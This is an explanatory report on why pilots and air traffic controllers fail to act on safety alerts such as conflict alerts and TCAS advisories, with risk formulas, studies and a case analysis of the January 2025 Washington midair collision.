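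In one report, an aircraft was flying at 6,000 feet on a route where the minimum was 6,400. The altitude warning flashed, but the controller wrongly remembered the minimum as 6,000 feet and assumed this was another erroneous alert. The controller accepted responsibility for knowing the correct altitude, but wrote that erroneous warnings "desensitize us to those alerts". Another controller described complacency about altitude warnings because aircraft often set them off while safely following their routes.

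Both reports concern altitude warnings, whereas Wickens and colleagues studied conflict alerts. Controllers may well have lost some trust in one type of alert but not the other. In the FAA's field study, en route controllers left altitude warnings unanswered more often than conflict alerts, but this could also be because a smaller share of the altitude warnings needed an answer. An assessor should therefore test for the cry-wolf effect separately for each type of alert, by checking whether operators respond worse to true alerts in places or periods with many false ones.

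In their 2021 study, Ruskin and colleagues classified 88 of 194 responses (about 45%) in reports involving conflict alerts as human misses. They counted a miss when the controller recognised the problem only after the alert, so a miss does not mean that the controller ignored the alert. In many of these cases, the alert presumably worked as designed. The researchers often had to infer from context whether the controller had noticed the problem before the alert. People choose whether to report an incident and tend to report serious ones, so the 45% does not estimate how often controllers overlook conflicts in ordinary traffic. The reports do show that some controllers depend on the alert to find a conflict, even though controllers usually act before it.

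### Compliance, reliance and over-trust

Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means taking silence as a sign that all is well and attending to something else. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. If a system gives many false alarms but never misses a hazard, its operators have as much reason to trust its silence as to doubt its alerts.

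Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately difficult to read. The students had to press a button when the gauge went outside a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, while a second had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave 32 false alarms but no misses, and a fourth group's missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. The groups with an aid agreed with it at these rates:

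| Aid | Alert, real failure | Alert, no failure | Silence, no failure | Silence, real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | did not occur | 93% | did not occur |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | did not occur |
| Many misses | 100% | did not occur | 82% | 5% |

The students with many false alarms answered 93% of the true alerts, even though 44% of their alerts were false. This again suggests that people who can check an alert don't simply ignore it. But these students accepted 35% of the false alarms, and overall they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than the students with no aid.

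False alarms affected reliance too. Before any alert sounded, these students tracked much less accurately than those with the perfect aid, probably because they were checking the gauge themselves, even though their aid never missed a failure. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. Each group had just eight people, and Manzey and colleagues say the wider evidence is mixed on whether the two kinds of error have separate effects.

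Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots tracked more accurately with an alert system that had more false alarms and fewer misses, perhaps because they felt able to leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent. These false alarms were less frequent than those in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which may be why they did less harm.

High reliance becomes dangerous when the system misses something. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automation too readily or to overlook what it does not report. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes from computer support. The students whose aid missed most failures caught 95% of those misses, but they knew they had to look for them. A controller whose software misses one conflict in a thousand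 gets little practice at finding missed conflicts, so the students' result is weak evidence of how well controllers would do.

To find over-trust, an assessor should look for losses of separation in which the software gave no alert and the controller did not act, and for controllers who rarely act until an alert activates. Counting unanswered alerts won't reveal over-trust, because the dangerous cases may have no alert. Both signs are most likely to appear in conflicts that are hard to picture from the radar display, where Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied on the alert system more but complied with it less.

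### Alerts that come too late to help

As the FAA's recordings showed, controllers often act before the alert and then have no reason to respond to it. An assessor can usually recognise this cause easily from the voice recording, which contains the instruction that resolved the conflict. If there is no earlier instruction, the controller may still have judged that the aircraft would pass safely, and the assessor would have to ask the controller.

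Alerts can also come too late for the intended response. In one of the incident reports, a controller received a runway alarm only after an aircraft had touched down, too late to tell the pilot to abandon the landing. An assessor who checks only whether the controller gave the required instruction would mistake this for non-compliance.

Unhelpful alerts still do harm. They interrupt controllers, who may then forget an action they had planned for later, according to the 2020 review by Ruskin and colleagues. Three former controllers interviewed for the 2021 study all complained of too many alarms. One said that conflict and altitude alerts went off "100 times a day" in the tower and made the same sound, so controllers had to look at the display to tell them apart. Some other alarms were so loud that controllers could not hear pilots calling, and people covered the alarms to muffle them.

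If people muffle an alarm because it is a nuisance, a controller may later fail to hear it when the danger is real. That controller would not be ignoring the alert, and training in trusting alarms would not help. An assessor should inspect the equipment and listen to it at the operator's position before concluding that someone heard an alert and dismissed it.

### Pilots who believe they can see the danger

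Pilots sometimes disregard a resolution advisory because they think they can see the other aircraft and avoid it themselves. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudging its path. Even if they are right at first, the other aircraft may change course. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an incident in which a crew on approach continued to descend against an advisory because they could see the other aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them.

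The same report contains EUROCONTROL's survey of 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 who had received an advisory in the previous five years and continued with the survey, 194 recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. When asked why, 131 gave a reason:

| Reason | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Saw or avoided the other aircraft visually | 59 |
| Advisory ended before they could respond | 20 |
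| Close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Contradictory instruction from a controller | 5 |
| Other | 21 |

Visual contact accounts for 45% of these reasons, or more than 70% when EUROCONTROL excludes those it considers potentially legitimate, such as being close to the ground. Only six pilots said they did not trust TCAS, so the survey gives little support to the idea that unnecessary advisories have made many pilots dismiss the system.

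EUROCONTROL estimated from the survey that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories, a far smaller share than in the radar data described earlier. Unlike the radar data, the survey showed no difference between types of advisory. Pilots may not remember weak or late responses as failures, so the survey is better evidence of why they knowingly depart from an advisory than of how often they fail to follow one.

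Low altitude is one clue that visual contact may be the reason. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. However, pilots near the ground may also have good reason not to descend. A crew's radio report that it has the traffic in sight is stronger evidence, although the crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

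### Conflicting instructions

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

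The Tupolev's crew responded to the danger but followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. The controller did not know which instruction TCAS had issued, so he could not correct the contradiction. Conflicting instructions are a different cause from distrust or inattention, and a louder alert would not resolve them. Crews need to know in advance which instruction takes priority.

Conflicting instructions seem to be an uncommon reason for not following TCAS, since only five of the 131 pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey gave it. They can still be very dangerous, because one aircraft may move into the path that TCAS has chosen for the other. In three of the seven incidents that EUROCONTROL describes in detail, pilots followed a controller instead of an advisory. EUROCONTROL chose those incidents as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens. An assessor can recognise such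 a case by comparing the radio recording with the advisory. The aircraft moves against the advisory, and a controller gives an instruction in that direction shortly before or during it.

### Organisations that grow used to alerts

Sometimes a whole workplace stops treating an alert as a reason to act. Staff find a way around a troublesome alarm, nothing bad happens, and the workaround starts to seem normal. New staff may learn it as normal practice. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, someone had inhibited a combustible gas alarm for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew at night. Ruskin and colleagues describe this in their 2020 review as one of the causes of the disaster.

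An incident report in the 2021 study gives a less extreme example. A runway safety system instructed a tower to send a landing aircraft around, but the controller let it land because the other aircraft had already left the runway. The person who filed the report later discussed this with the crew and found that they thought complying with the system was optional, although it was mandatory. Blaming the controller would have missed the problem, because colleagues shared the misunderstanding.

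An organisation can also know about a danger without telling the people who need to know. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance. Investigators found that many United Airlines pilots already knew about problems with that approach, but the information had not spread beyond their airline. According to Ruskin and colleagues, the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response.

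These are case histories, and two of them became known because people died, so they cannot show how often such habits develop or how many do no harm. But they suggest that if several shifts leave the same alert unanswered, or equipment logs show that it has been off for months, the cause is probably training, equipment or management. An assessor should also ask staff what they would do if the alert activated now, because people who regard a workaround as normal are unlikely to report it as a problem.

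## Calculating the added risk

Once an assessor has estimated how often people fail to act on real alerts, a short formula gives the expected number of extra failures. The result will be badly wrong if the estimate is based on the wrong alerts or averages over large differences between situations or people.

### The basic formula

Let *h* be the number of hazards per hour that will end in a failure unless someone acts on an alert. A failure might be a loss of separation or a collision, depending on what the assessor wants to measure. The system detects a hazard with probability *d*. People fail to act on a share *q* of the resulting true alerts, and when they do act, the action works with probability *s*. All three steps must succeed to prevent the failure, and the probability of that is *d*(1 − *q*)*s*. Failures therefore occur at a rate of

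*h*[1 − *d*(1 − *q*)*s*].

Suppose that *d* and *s* are both 98%. If people act on every true alert, 4.0% of hazards still end in failure. If they miss one true alert in ten, the figure is 13.6%, and if they miss two in ten, it is 23.2%. The 13.6% is about 136 failures in 1,000 hazards. The system fails to detect 20 of the hazards, people do not act on 98 of the other 980, and the action fails in about 18 of the remaining 882.

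The failure rate rises linearly, by 0.96 percentage points for each percentage point of non-response. But the starting rate is so low that 10% non-response multiplies it by 3.4. In a worse system, where *d* and *s* are both 80%, 36% of hazards end in failure even if operators respond to every alert. The same 10% non-response raises that to 42.4%, which is about 1.2 times as high. Non-response therefore increases the failure rate by the largest proportion when the rest of the system works well.

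A large multiple can still mean few accidents. If a hazard arises once in 10,000 hours, a 10% non-response rate raises failures from about 4 to about 14 per million hours. An assessor should report both the multiple and the absolute number, since either alone can mislead.

The formula assumes that only a response to the alert can prevent the failure. Controllers often resolve a conflict before the alert activates, so the assessor should leave those conflicts out of both *h* and *q*. The formula also assumes that a response never creates a new hazard, which is not quite true of TCAS.

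### Which non-response rate to use

Using the share of all alerts that people leave unanswered as *q* can overstate the risk, though that share is the easiest to measure. With the FAA's figure of 62% for en route conflict alerts, the formula predicts that more than 63% of hazards will end in failure, yet none of those unanswered alerts involved an operational error.

The overall non-response rate is a poor guide to *q* when most alerts are false. Suppose a controller receives 110 alerts, of which ten are real, and correctly ignores all 100 false ones. If the controller also misses one real alert, the overall rate is 91.8% and *q* is 10%. If the controller misses five, *q* is 50%, but the overall rate rises only to 95.5%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a sample of recordings, even though the controller would be missing five times as many real alerts.

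The assessor should estimate *q* only from alerts that were true and still needed action. There are usually few of these, so the calculation should use a range for *q* instead of a single figure. For the FAA's controllers, the upper limit on *q* calculated earlier was about 4%, or 14% if only 20 alerts had needed action. With *d* and *s* at 98%, the failure rate would be between 4.0% and 7.8% of hazards using the 4% limit, and could reach about 17% using the 14% limit.

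### When people respond least where the danger is greatest

Even a correct average can give the wrong risk. Suppose that traffic situations come in two equally common types, and that one type carries nine tenths of the hazard. People miss 18% of true alerts in the dangerous type and 2% in the other. The plain average is 10%, but the share of hazards that people miss is

0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2% = 16.4%.

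With *d* and *s* at 98%, 19.7% of hazards end in failure, whereas using the average non-response rate of 10% would give 13.6%. If people instead missed 2% of alerts of the dangerous type and 18% of the other, the average would still be 10%, but they would miss only 3.6% of hazards, and 7.4% of hazards would end in failure.

The general rule uses covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. If *r* is the amount of hazard in each situation, the share of hazards that people miss equals

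average *q* + cov(*q*, *r*) / average *r*.

In the first example, the second term adds 6.4 percentage points. This term is zero if non-response is unrelated to danger, and negative if people respond more reliably when the danger is greater.

Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, estimated how much this matters for TCAS. They used recordings made between 2008 and 2016 by a network of US radars, most of them near large airports, and selected 80,955 encounters in which the first resolution advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate was 1,500. Even by this lenient test, pilots responded in only 56% of encounters.

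To find out what influenced the response, they built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Software learned the arrows from the data. Five properties of the encounter had a direct link to the pilot's response:

- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
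- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed

The first two had the most influence. The response rate varied widely between situations:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 100% | 56% |
| Descend advisory | 37% | 77% |
| Climb advisory | 64% | 44% |
| Approach to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
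| Advisory reverses current climb or descent | 35% | 29% |
| Reversal during a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |

Part of this variation comes from how a response is defined. An aircraft that is already descending at 500 feet a minute passes the test for a descend advisory even if the pilot does nothing. On parallel approaches, when the two aircraft were less than a nautical mile apart and the pilot was already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet a minute, the estimated response rate was 99.98% for a descend advisory and 4.4% for a climb advisory. The 99.98% mostly reflects the fact that aircraft descend to land, so the 4.4% is better evidence of how pilots respond to advisories.

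Londner and Moss then turned the five properties into a table of response probabilities and used it in a simulation. They generated nearly four million encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, because radar recordings contain too few dangerous ones. The model deliberately produces many near collisions and gives each a low weight to reflect how rare it really is. They measured danger by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio is safer.

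They ran the simulation with a uniform response rate of 66%, and again with the rates from the table, which averaged 66% across the simulated encounters. The risk ratio was higher with the varying rates, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. The uniform rate understated the risk because the simulated pilots tended to respond less often in encounters where responding would have helped more.

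This is good evidence that an average can mislead, but the 21% figure is less certain. Response rates fell most sharply in simulated encounters where two level aircraft typically flew head-on and had to manoeuvre to avoid a potential collision. The rates for these encounters came from recorded encounters with similar values for the five properties. Some of the recorded encounters involved aircraft on parallel paths, where the pilots could probably see each other and safely ignore the advisory. Pilots in a real head-on encounter might respond more often, which would reduce the difference. The radar data also don't include pilots' conversations with controllers or show whether the pilots had seen the other aircraft.

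The results apply only to encounters that begin with a climb or descend advisory. These made up about 20% of the simulated encounters but accounted for 88% of the risk that would exist without TCAS. An assessor who looked only at the most common advisories, which tell pilots to level off, would miss most of that risk.

### One alert in ten, or one operator in ten

Londner and Moss's simulation also assumed that a pilot follows either all of the advisories in an encounter or none of them. Such an assumption matters whenever the same hazard raises more than one alert.

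In one hypothetical group of controllers, every controller ignores one alert in ten, at random. In a second group, one controller in ten ignores every alert and the others ignore none. Both groups have a non-response rate of 10%. If each hazard raises only one alert, they also miss the same share of hazards.

Suppose that each hazard raises three successive alerts to the same controller, and that a response to any of them is enough. In the first group, the chance of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In the second group, it is 10%, which is 100 times as high, because the extra alerts make no difference to a controller who never responds.

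Real groups probably fall between these extremes. If a fifth of controllers ignore half of their alerts and the rest ignore none, the average is again 10%, and the chance of missing all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

Lapses can also be linked when all controllers are equally reliable. A controller dealing with an emergency may miss three alerts in a row because the distraction lasts through all of them. If a controller misses the first alert 10% of the time, and each later one 50% of the time after missing those before it, the chance of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 2.5%, even though no controller is persistently unresponsive. To tell distraction from persistent unresponsiveness, the assessor has to follow the same controllers over different shifts. Misses caused by distraction should come in short runs and be spread across controllers.

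To calculate the risk, the assessor needs to know how often people miss the second alert after missing the first. Multiplying the overall miss rate by itself is valid only if the lapses are independent, and there is reason to doubt this for pilots. In EUROCONTROL's radar data, most pilots who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, and still had one at 12 seconds, had still not responded.

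Later alerts also leave less time, so responding to them is less likely to work. Suppose that the system detects 98% of hazards, and that an action works 98% of the time after the first alert, 80% after the second and 40% after the third. If every controller ignores one alert in ten at random, 6.2% of hazards end in failure. If one controller in ten ignores every alert, 13.6% do. This difference is still large, but much smaller than the hundredfold difference in missed hazards, because undetected hazards and failed actions add to the failures in both cases.

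The same average risk can also be spread unevenly across aircraft. With one alert per hazard and *d* and *s* at 98%, the average failure rate is 13.6% in both groups. Every aircraft in the first group faces that rate, but in the second group the rate is 4.0% for aircraft under a responsive controller and 100% for those under a controller who ignores every alert.

### How pilot response changes the benefit of TCAS

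Published TCAS simulations estimate what happens when people do not respond. Two crews may be able to act on the same hazard, so the basic formula needs some changes.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of US traffic. A simulated pilot either responded exactly as TCAS assumes or did nothing. They compared the results with earlier ones from a model of European traffic:

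| Encounter | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One pilot responds, the other ignores the advisory | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| One pilot responds, the other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

In the US model, one pilot's failure to respond makes a near mid-air collision six times as likely. The rate rises from one in about 1.2 million flight hours to one in about 206,000. The European ratio is higher partly because more of the aircraft in those encounters were climbing or descending, which makes it harder for TCAS to predict their altitude. In both models, an aircraft whose pilot ignores the advisory is only slightly less dangerous to the other aircraft than one without TCAS.

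Some of the added risk comes from the pilot who does respond. When one aircraft follows its TCAS advisory and the other does not make the movement that advisory was based on, the result can be a near collision that would not have happened without TCAS. Espindle and colleagues found that these became about 14 times as common when one pilot stopped responding, while near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent became about four times as common. The basic formula leaves out the near collisions that TCAS causes, so it would understate the harm.

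These ratios also make it possible to estimate the risk when a share *p* of pilots do not respond. If neither pilot responds, TCAS has no effect, and the risk ratio is 100%. If pilots respond independently and equally often in all encounters, the overall risk ratio is

(1 − *p*)² × (ratio if both respond) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (ratio if one responds) + *p*² × 100%.

This gives the following results:

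| Pilots who do not respond | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 26.4% |

The basic formula is linear, but in this one the risk rises faster as more pilots stop responding, because encounters in which neither pilot acts become more common. If both crews tend to ignore advisories in the same encounters, the true risk will be higher than the figures in the table.

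The average risk ratio is the same whether every pilot ignores one advisory in ten or one pilot in ten ignores all of them, provided that pilots meet at random. In the second case, however, the US figures imply a ratio of about 2.4% for pilots who always respond and 18.6% for those who never do. The pilots who never respond also raise the risk for the others, whose ratio would be 1.6% if everyone responded.

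Estimates of the benefit of TCAS differ widely, largely because they are based on different assumptions about pilots and equipment. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues say that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and respond, and about 8 if only one aircraft has it. In a presentation, EUROCONTROL gives a factor of about five and says that the reduction grows as compliance improves. The factor of 62 applies to perfect pilots in fully equipped aircraft, so it is not suitable for estimating the risk in ordinary traffic.

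Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, tried to estimate the benefit in practice. (ACAS II is the international name for TCAS.) They combined simulations with estimates of how often each part of the system fails, including cases where TCAS never detects the other aircraft. The table shows one pilot's risk of collision as a share of the risk without TCAS, when other pilots behave as usual:

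| How the pilot responds to advisories | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Always and accurately | 13.2% |
| Always, with typical accuracy | 23.7% |
| As a typical pilot does | 27.8% |
| Always, but slowly | 36.8% |
| Never | 45.8% |

A pilot who never responds to advisories faces about 1.6 times the risk of a typical pilot and 3.5 times that of an ideal one. Even then, the remaining risk is well below 100%, presumably because the traffic display still helps the pilot see other aircraft. If a pilot's risk rises linearly with the share of advisories ignored, these figures imply that Arino and colleagues assumed typical pilots ignore about 19%.

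A pilot who always responds slowly does worse than the typical pilot, who sometimes doesn't respond at all. Late or weak responses therefore lower *s* in the basic formula, because counting them as successes would understate the risk. When Arino and colleagues simulated the TCAS instructions without the other parts of the system, the risk ratio was 9.0% if all pilots responded as TCAS assumes and 63.3% if all responded slowly. More than half of the 63.3% came from collisions that would not have happened without TCAS.

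Arino and colleagues based their slow response on very little data: recordings of 56 advisories that required a change of vertical speed, only 31 of which pilots reacted to. None of the reactions came close to the standard one. Some were slow and weak, while others went further than the advisory required. The simulation is good evidence that slow responses matter, but it can't show how common they are today. Arino and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of the other failures also rely partly on judgement.

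### Varying the share of pilots who do not respond

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) studies a collision avoidance system for helicopters and air taxis that could tell the pilot to change altitude, turn or change speed. The simulations varied the probability that a pilot ignores every instruction. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.301% per encounter if the pilot did nothing, and 0.0017% if the pilot followed both vertical and horizontal instructions.

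With a 10% chance that the pilot would ignore everything, the probability rose to 0.033%, about 20 times the figure for full response. About nine tenths of this risk came from the 10% of encounters in which the pilot did nothing. The rest came from encounters in which the pilot responded, including some in which the pilot followed only one of the two instructions. As in the basic formula, when the system otherwise works very well, a modest rate of non-response accounts for most of the risk.

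Adding speed instructions raised the risk by 44%, even though a pilot who followed all three kinds of instruction was slightly safer than one who followed two. Some simulated pilots followed only the speed instruction, which was much less effective than the others. The result depends on the assumption by Katz and colleagues that the chance of ignoring every instruction stayed at 10% and that pilots were equally likely to follow each kind, so the chance of following any particular instruction fell from about 68% with two kinds to 54% with three. If pilots followed the vertical and horizontal instructions as often as before, the extra instruction would do little harm.

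The simulation also used the same response probabilities in every encounter. Londner and Moss's results suggest this could understate the risk if the pilots of these aircraft also respond least when a response would help most.

None of these simulations measures the effect of controllers ignoring conflict alerts. When controllers ignore alerts, TCAS has more conflicts to resolve, so the effects of non-response by controllers and by pilots multiply. In the earlier example, 10% non-response by controllers multiplied the number of unresolved conflicts by 3.4. On the US figures, 10% non-response by pilots multiplies the share that TCAS leaves unresolved by about 2.5. Together they would raise the risk of a near mid-air collision almost ninefold. This estimate assumes that pilots are as likely to respond after a controller's mistake as at any other time, and that TCAS handles the conflicts controllers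 miss as well as it handles others.

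## Allowing for traffic density and workload

The calculations so far assume that hazards arise, and people fail to respond, at the same rates in quiet and busy traffic. Higher traffic density, meaning more aircraft in a given airspace at one time, can raise both rates. More aircraft produce more conflicts and add to the controller's workload, the total demand that current tasks make on their time and attention. An assessor who measures non-response on a quiet morning and applies the result to a busy evening will probably understate the risk.

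### How conflicts multiply

It takes two aircraft to make a conflict, so the number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs. Each of *n* aircraft can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting them this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Doubling the traffic therefore multiplies the pairs by about 4.2.

Suppose, for illustration, that every pair of aircraft is equally likely to come into conflict, and that controllers miss 5% of conflicts with 10 aircraft and 15% with 20. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so the number of missed conflicts is proportional to 45 × 5%, or 2.25, in the first case and 190 × 15%, or 28.5, in the second. Missed conflicts therefore grow about thirteenfold when traffic doubles. Total failures grow less steeply, because a few conflicts end badly even when the controller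 responds. If detection and action each work 98% of the time, as in the earlier risk formula, total failures grow about ninefold.

A short busy period can therefore account for most of the missed conflicts. If the same airspace holds 10 aircraft for four fifths of the time and 20 for the remaining fifth, the busy fifth produces 76% of the missed conflicts. An assessor who used the average traffic of 12 aircraft and the average non-response rate of 7% would underestimate missed conflicts by 38%. Calculating missed conflicts separately for each level of traffic and then combining the results is more accurate.

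The number of pairs of aircraft is only a rough guide to the number of conflicts, because controllers keep most aircraft apart by sending them along different routes and at different altitudes. When aircraft line up to land on one runway, each mainly has to keep clear of the one ahead, so conflicts grow roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft.

The layout of the routes can affect the risk of conflict more than the number of aircraft pairs does. At Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where the helicopter and the airliner collided in January 2025, a helicopter route passed beneath the approach to runway 33. Homendy said investigators examined 523 helicopter flights along the part of the route that included the collision site and found that 260 had exceeded the route's altitude limits at some point. Two aircraft on those crossing paths were presumably much more likely to conflict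 than a pair chosen at random.

### How alerts fill an operator's time

Suppose an operator receives 60 alerts an hour and spends 45 seconds on each. Handling them takes 45 minutes, or 75% of the operator's time. At 120 alerts an hour, the operator has time for only 80, so at least 40, a third of the total, go unhandled however diligent the operator is.

The share of alerts that the operator cannot handle is higher if the operator has other duties. If those duties take 40% of the hour, 36 minutes remain, which is enough for 48 alerts. The operator then cannot handle 12 of the alerts if 60 arrive in that hour, or 72 if 120 arrive. The same arithmetic applies to a person who reviews flags about AI systems.

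Delays become serious well before the operator runs out of time, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, spending a time *t* on each, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on an alert as

*ρt* / 2(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. With 30 alerts an hour at 45 seconds each, *ρ* is 37.5% and the average wait is about 14 seconds. With 60 alerts an hour, *ρ* is 75% and the average wait is about 68 seconds. The number of alerts has doubled, but the wait is five times as long. In an earlier example, a controller had 25 seconds to give an instruction. An operator with 60 alerts an hour would often miss that deadline, even though the hour contains enough time for every alert.

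Controllers can do better than this by dismissing some alerts at a glance and dealing first with those that look urgent, but only if they can tell which are urgent. At Reagan National, conflict alerts looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, so controllers had to judge the urgency from the traffic.

Recordings of a real controller's work provide a check on such a time budget. According to the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower controller spent 49% of the 18 minutes before the collision speaking to aircraft or listening to them, and 60% of the last two minutes. These figures are a minimum for his workload, since he also had to scan the runways, look at the radar display and plan what to do next.

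Conflict alerts activated five times in those 18 minutes, a rate of about 17 an hour. Even if each had needed 45 seconds of his attention, they would have taken up only about a fifth of his time. The alerts alone could not have overloaded him, but they competed with his other work for his attention. An assessor who counts only alerts would therefore leave out most of a controller's workload.

### How heavy traffic weakens a response

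A busy operator may respond but choose a poorer action. Homendy explains that controllers under high workload and time pressure have less mental capacity for unusual situations, so they may choose a response that takes less thought. This lowers the chance that an action works, in addition to any increase in non-response. In the earlier illustration, if heavier traffic also reduced that chance from 98% to 90%, failures would grow about twelvefold instead of ninefold.

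In alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, an extra task affected participants' responses, which is some evidence that workload affects whether people respond at all. The participants were not controllers, however, and their task was much simpler than managing traffic.

Dense traffic also leaves less time to act, because aircraft are closer together. If one aircraft turns towards another and they close at 300 knots, they meet in two minutes if they start ten nautical miles apart, but in 36 seconds if they start three miles apart. A controller who needs 20 seconds to notice the problem and speak has 100 seconds left in the first case and 16 in the second.

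Avoiding one aircraft can also mean flying towards another. Suppose a turn has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of creating a conflict with each of the other aircraft nearby. With eight others, the chance of at least one new conflict is about 15%, and with 18 others it is about 30%. The controller then has to resolve the new conflict too, in less time. A controller would normally choose a turn that looked clear, but fewer turns are clear in crowded airspace.

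Controllers in Washington faced a similar problem. Without visual separation, they would have had to keep helicopters and airplanes 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The NTSB concluded that always doing this would probably have forced them to hold helicopters often, and perhaps to send airliners around for another approach. Both would have added to the congestion and the controllers' workload. The controllers therefore let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight whenever the weather allowed.

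That reduced the controllers' workload by relying on pilots to see each other's aircraft, which they often do late. The NTSB cites a model, based on flight tests, of two aircraft approaching each other at 120 knots in daylight. In the model, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before the collision. Pilots who know where to look should do better, but at Reagan National the pilots were often looking for one set of lights among many at night.

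### The traffic before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, one controller at Reagan National was working local control, which handles airplanes landing and taking off, and helicopter control at the same time. The NTSB counted the aircraft he was handling at several moments before the collision. The last column shows the result of applying the pair formula to each count.

| Time before collision | All aircraft | Helicopters | Possible pairs |
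|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 | 28 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 | 28 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 | 66 |

Between the seven-minute and 90-second counts, the number of aircraft rose by half and the number of pairs more than doubled. Four of the 12 aircraft in the last row were on the ground, so only the other eight could collide in the air. Those eight formed 28 pairs, 15 of which paired an airplane with a helicopter.

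The controller also had to talk more, averaging about 7.7 transmissions a minute in the last three minutes before the collision, up from about 4.5 earlier in the evening. Radio calls began to overlap. An American Airlines crew approaching runway 1 called at the same moment as an Air Force helicopter, and a medical helicopter partly blocked the crew's second call. The crew called a third time five seconds before the collision, and the controller was dealing with that call at the moment of impact.

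The controller told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident, when he had about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for a second controller but did not, because a helicopter then left the airspace. He believed his workload was falling around the time of the accident, but the counts show it was rising. An assessor should therefore compare what operators say about workload with a record of what they were handling.

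One attempt to cope with the traffic helped create the conflict. Arrivals on runway 1 were too close together to let waiting airplanes take off, so the controller asked the crew of the airliner, flight 5342, to land on runway 33 instead, and they agreed. This was a common way to make room at the airport, but it took the airliner across the helicopter route.

Moving flight 5342 to runway 33 also put it where the helicopter crew were unlikely to look. In the previous year, only 5–7% of airplanes arriving from the south had landed on that runway. Homendy says the helicopter's instructor pilot probably saw one of the airplanes lined up for runway 1 and thought it was flight 5342. A count of aircraft would not reflect this part of the risk, because the runway change did not alter the count.

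### Measures that should have limited the workload

Higher traffic density need not lead to more missed conflicts if managers limit the traffic or add staff. Records from a well-run facility may therefore show little connection between traffic and non-response, because a second controller takes over part of the work whenever it gets busy. Several of these protections were weak or absent at Reagan National. To find the effect of workload, an assessor should compare the number of aircraft per controller, not just the number in the airspace.

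The FAA limited the airport to 67 scheduled flights an hour. But Brian Soper (2026), who led the investigation's air traffic control group, told the NTSB's board that some airlines grouped their flights into the first and last half hours of a two-hour block, and that traffic at times reached 80 or more flights an hour. A limit for each clock hour cannot prevent this, because airlines could use all of one hour's allowance in its second half and all of the next hour's in its first half, which would put 134 flights within 60 minutes. A controller has to handle every aircraft as it comes, so the number in the next few minutes matters more than the hourly total.

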